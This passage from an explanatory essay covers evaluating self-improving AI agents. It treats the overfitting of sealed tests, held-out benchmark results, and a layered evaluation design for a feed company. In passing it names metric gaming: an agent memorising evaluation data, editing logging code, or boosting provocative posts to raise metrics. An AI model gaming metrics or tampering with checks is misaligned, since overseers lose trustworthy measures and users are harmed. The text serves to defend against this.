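However, a sealed test becomes less reliable as a loop uses it. Each decision reveals something about the hidden data, and the best of 100 hidden scores is partly luck, just like the best of 100 A/B tests. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested their final agent on four benchmarks that had never influenced the selection, and it matched or beat the human-designed agent on all of them. It scored 1,790 points to the human-designed agent's 1,511 on a set of programming contest problems, and the two scored about the same on a set of machine-learning research tasks.

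A feed company could arrange its evaluation in the same three layers. The agent would work freely with logged data and offline metrics. The company would use an A/B test to decide which changes to keep, with logging code and metrics that the agent cannot edit. Satisfaction surveys and a long-running holdback would show whether the accepted changes had helped, and the company would keep those results from the agent and out of its memory. Only this last layer measures something close to the goal. Without it, the loop would be well protected against an agent that memorises the evaluation data, but would have little protection against one that raises its metrics by promoting provocative posts.

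The company will want to act on bad survey results, but if it rejects changes because of them, the loop will also select for good survey results, even if the agent never sees an answer. The company could use one set of questions for decisions and another, put to different users, for occasional audits. It should also report the results separately instead of adding them into one score. In the Quran experiment, two unusual recordings reversed the ranking of the agents, and the total score alone would not have shown why.
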